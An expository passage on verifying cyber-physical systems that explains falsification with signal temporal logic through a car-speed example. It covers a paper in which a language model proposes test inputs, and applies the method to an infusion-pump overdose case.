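These shares need careful interpretation because Li and colleagues chose the papers themselves and left out research on how people interact with such systems, which lowers the count for human behaviour. Many controllers also have no camera, so their proofs need no assumption about one. Nor does a count measure importance, since an entire guarantee can depend on a single assumption about perception. Even so, the survey is good evidence that published proofs cover their models in detail but include little about how the machine detects what is in front of it, which a world model for a home would depend on heavily.

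### Searching for a violation instead

When engineers can't prove that a system meets its specification, they can search for a run that violates it. This is called falsification, and it needs a simulator and a specification written as a formula in signal temporal logic. The search varies the inputs to minimize the formula's robustness until it finds a negative value, which means the run violates the specification. This is about Level 4 on the scale for verifiers.

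*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) explains it with a simulated car that has an automatic gearbox. The car's speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds, so the robustness is 120 minus the highest speed in that time. Ten numbers describe a test drive: seven throttle positions and three brake positions, spaced evenly over 50 seconds, with the values in between interpolated.

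With the throttle fully open at the first three points and closed after that, the car reaches 119.6 within the 20 seconds, which gives a robustness of about 0.4. It begins to slow after about 17 seconds. With full throttle throughout, it reaches 120.2 and the robustness is about −0.2, so the second drive is a counterexample.

An ordinary search program sets ten unnamed numbers and finds their effects by trial and error. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues have a language model choose the numbers instead. The model reads the specification and the names of the inputs and outputs, then proposes one test drive. It receives the resulting robustness and the output values, including those at the moment that determined the result, and tries again.

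This method needed fewer simulations on average than existing tools on 14 of 21 standard test specifications. On six, the model usually found a violation at the first attempt. Anyone who knows what a throttle is would try full throttle first. The test problems are public, so the model's training data may also have included some of them.

Using a language model's common sense is reasonable here because the simulator checks every suggestion, so a wrong guess wastes one simulation. If the model is used to write safety rules instead, a wrong rule can end up in the specification.

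Falsification would have suited the drug pump, whose overdose Vašíček and colleagues found partly by luck. A search could have varied the times of the three bolus requests and measured robustness as the limit minus the highest four-hour total. Robustness is 26.5 − 26 = 0.5 millilitres for the late requests, which the pump handled correctly, and 26.5 − 27 = −0.5 millilitres for the early ones, which led to the overdose. On the published figures, the pump grants a third bolus at any time before about minute 295, so even random request times in the first eight hours should expose the fault within a few dozen simulations.

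If a falsifier finds no counterexample, that is much weaker evidence than a proof. It doesn't give a statistical bound, as testing a sensor on independent images does, because the falsifier doesn't draw its runs at random.

Falsification, like proof, needs a model of the surroundings and a specification. A search over button-press times would find the overdose but, like abduction, would miss the danger to the sleeping patient.
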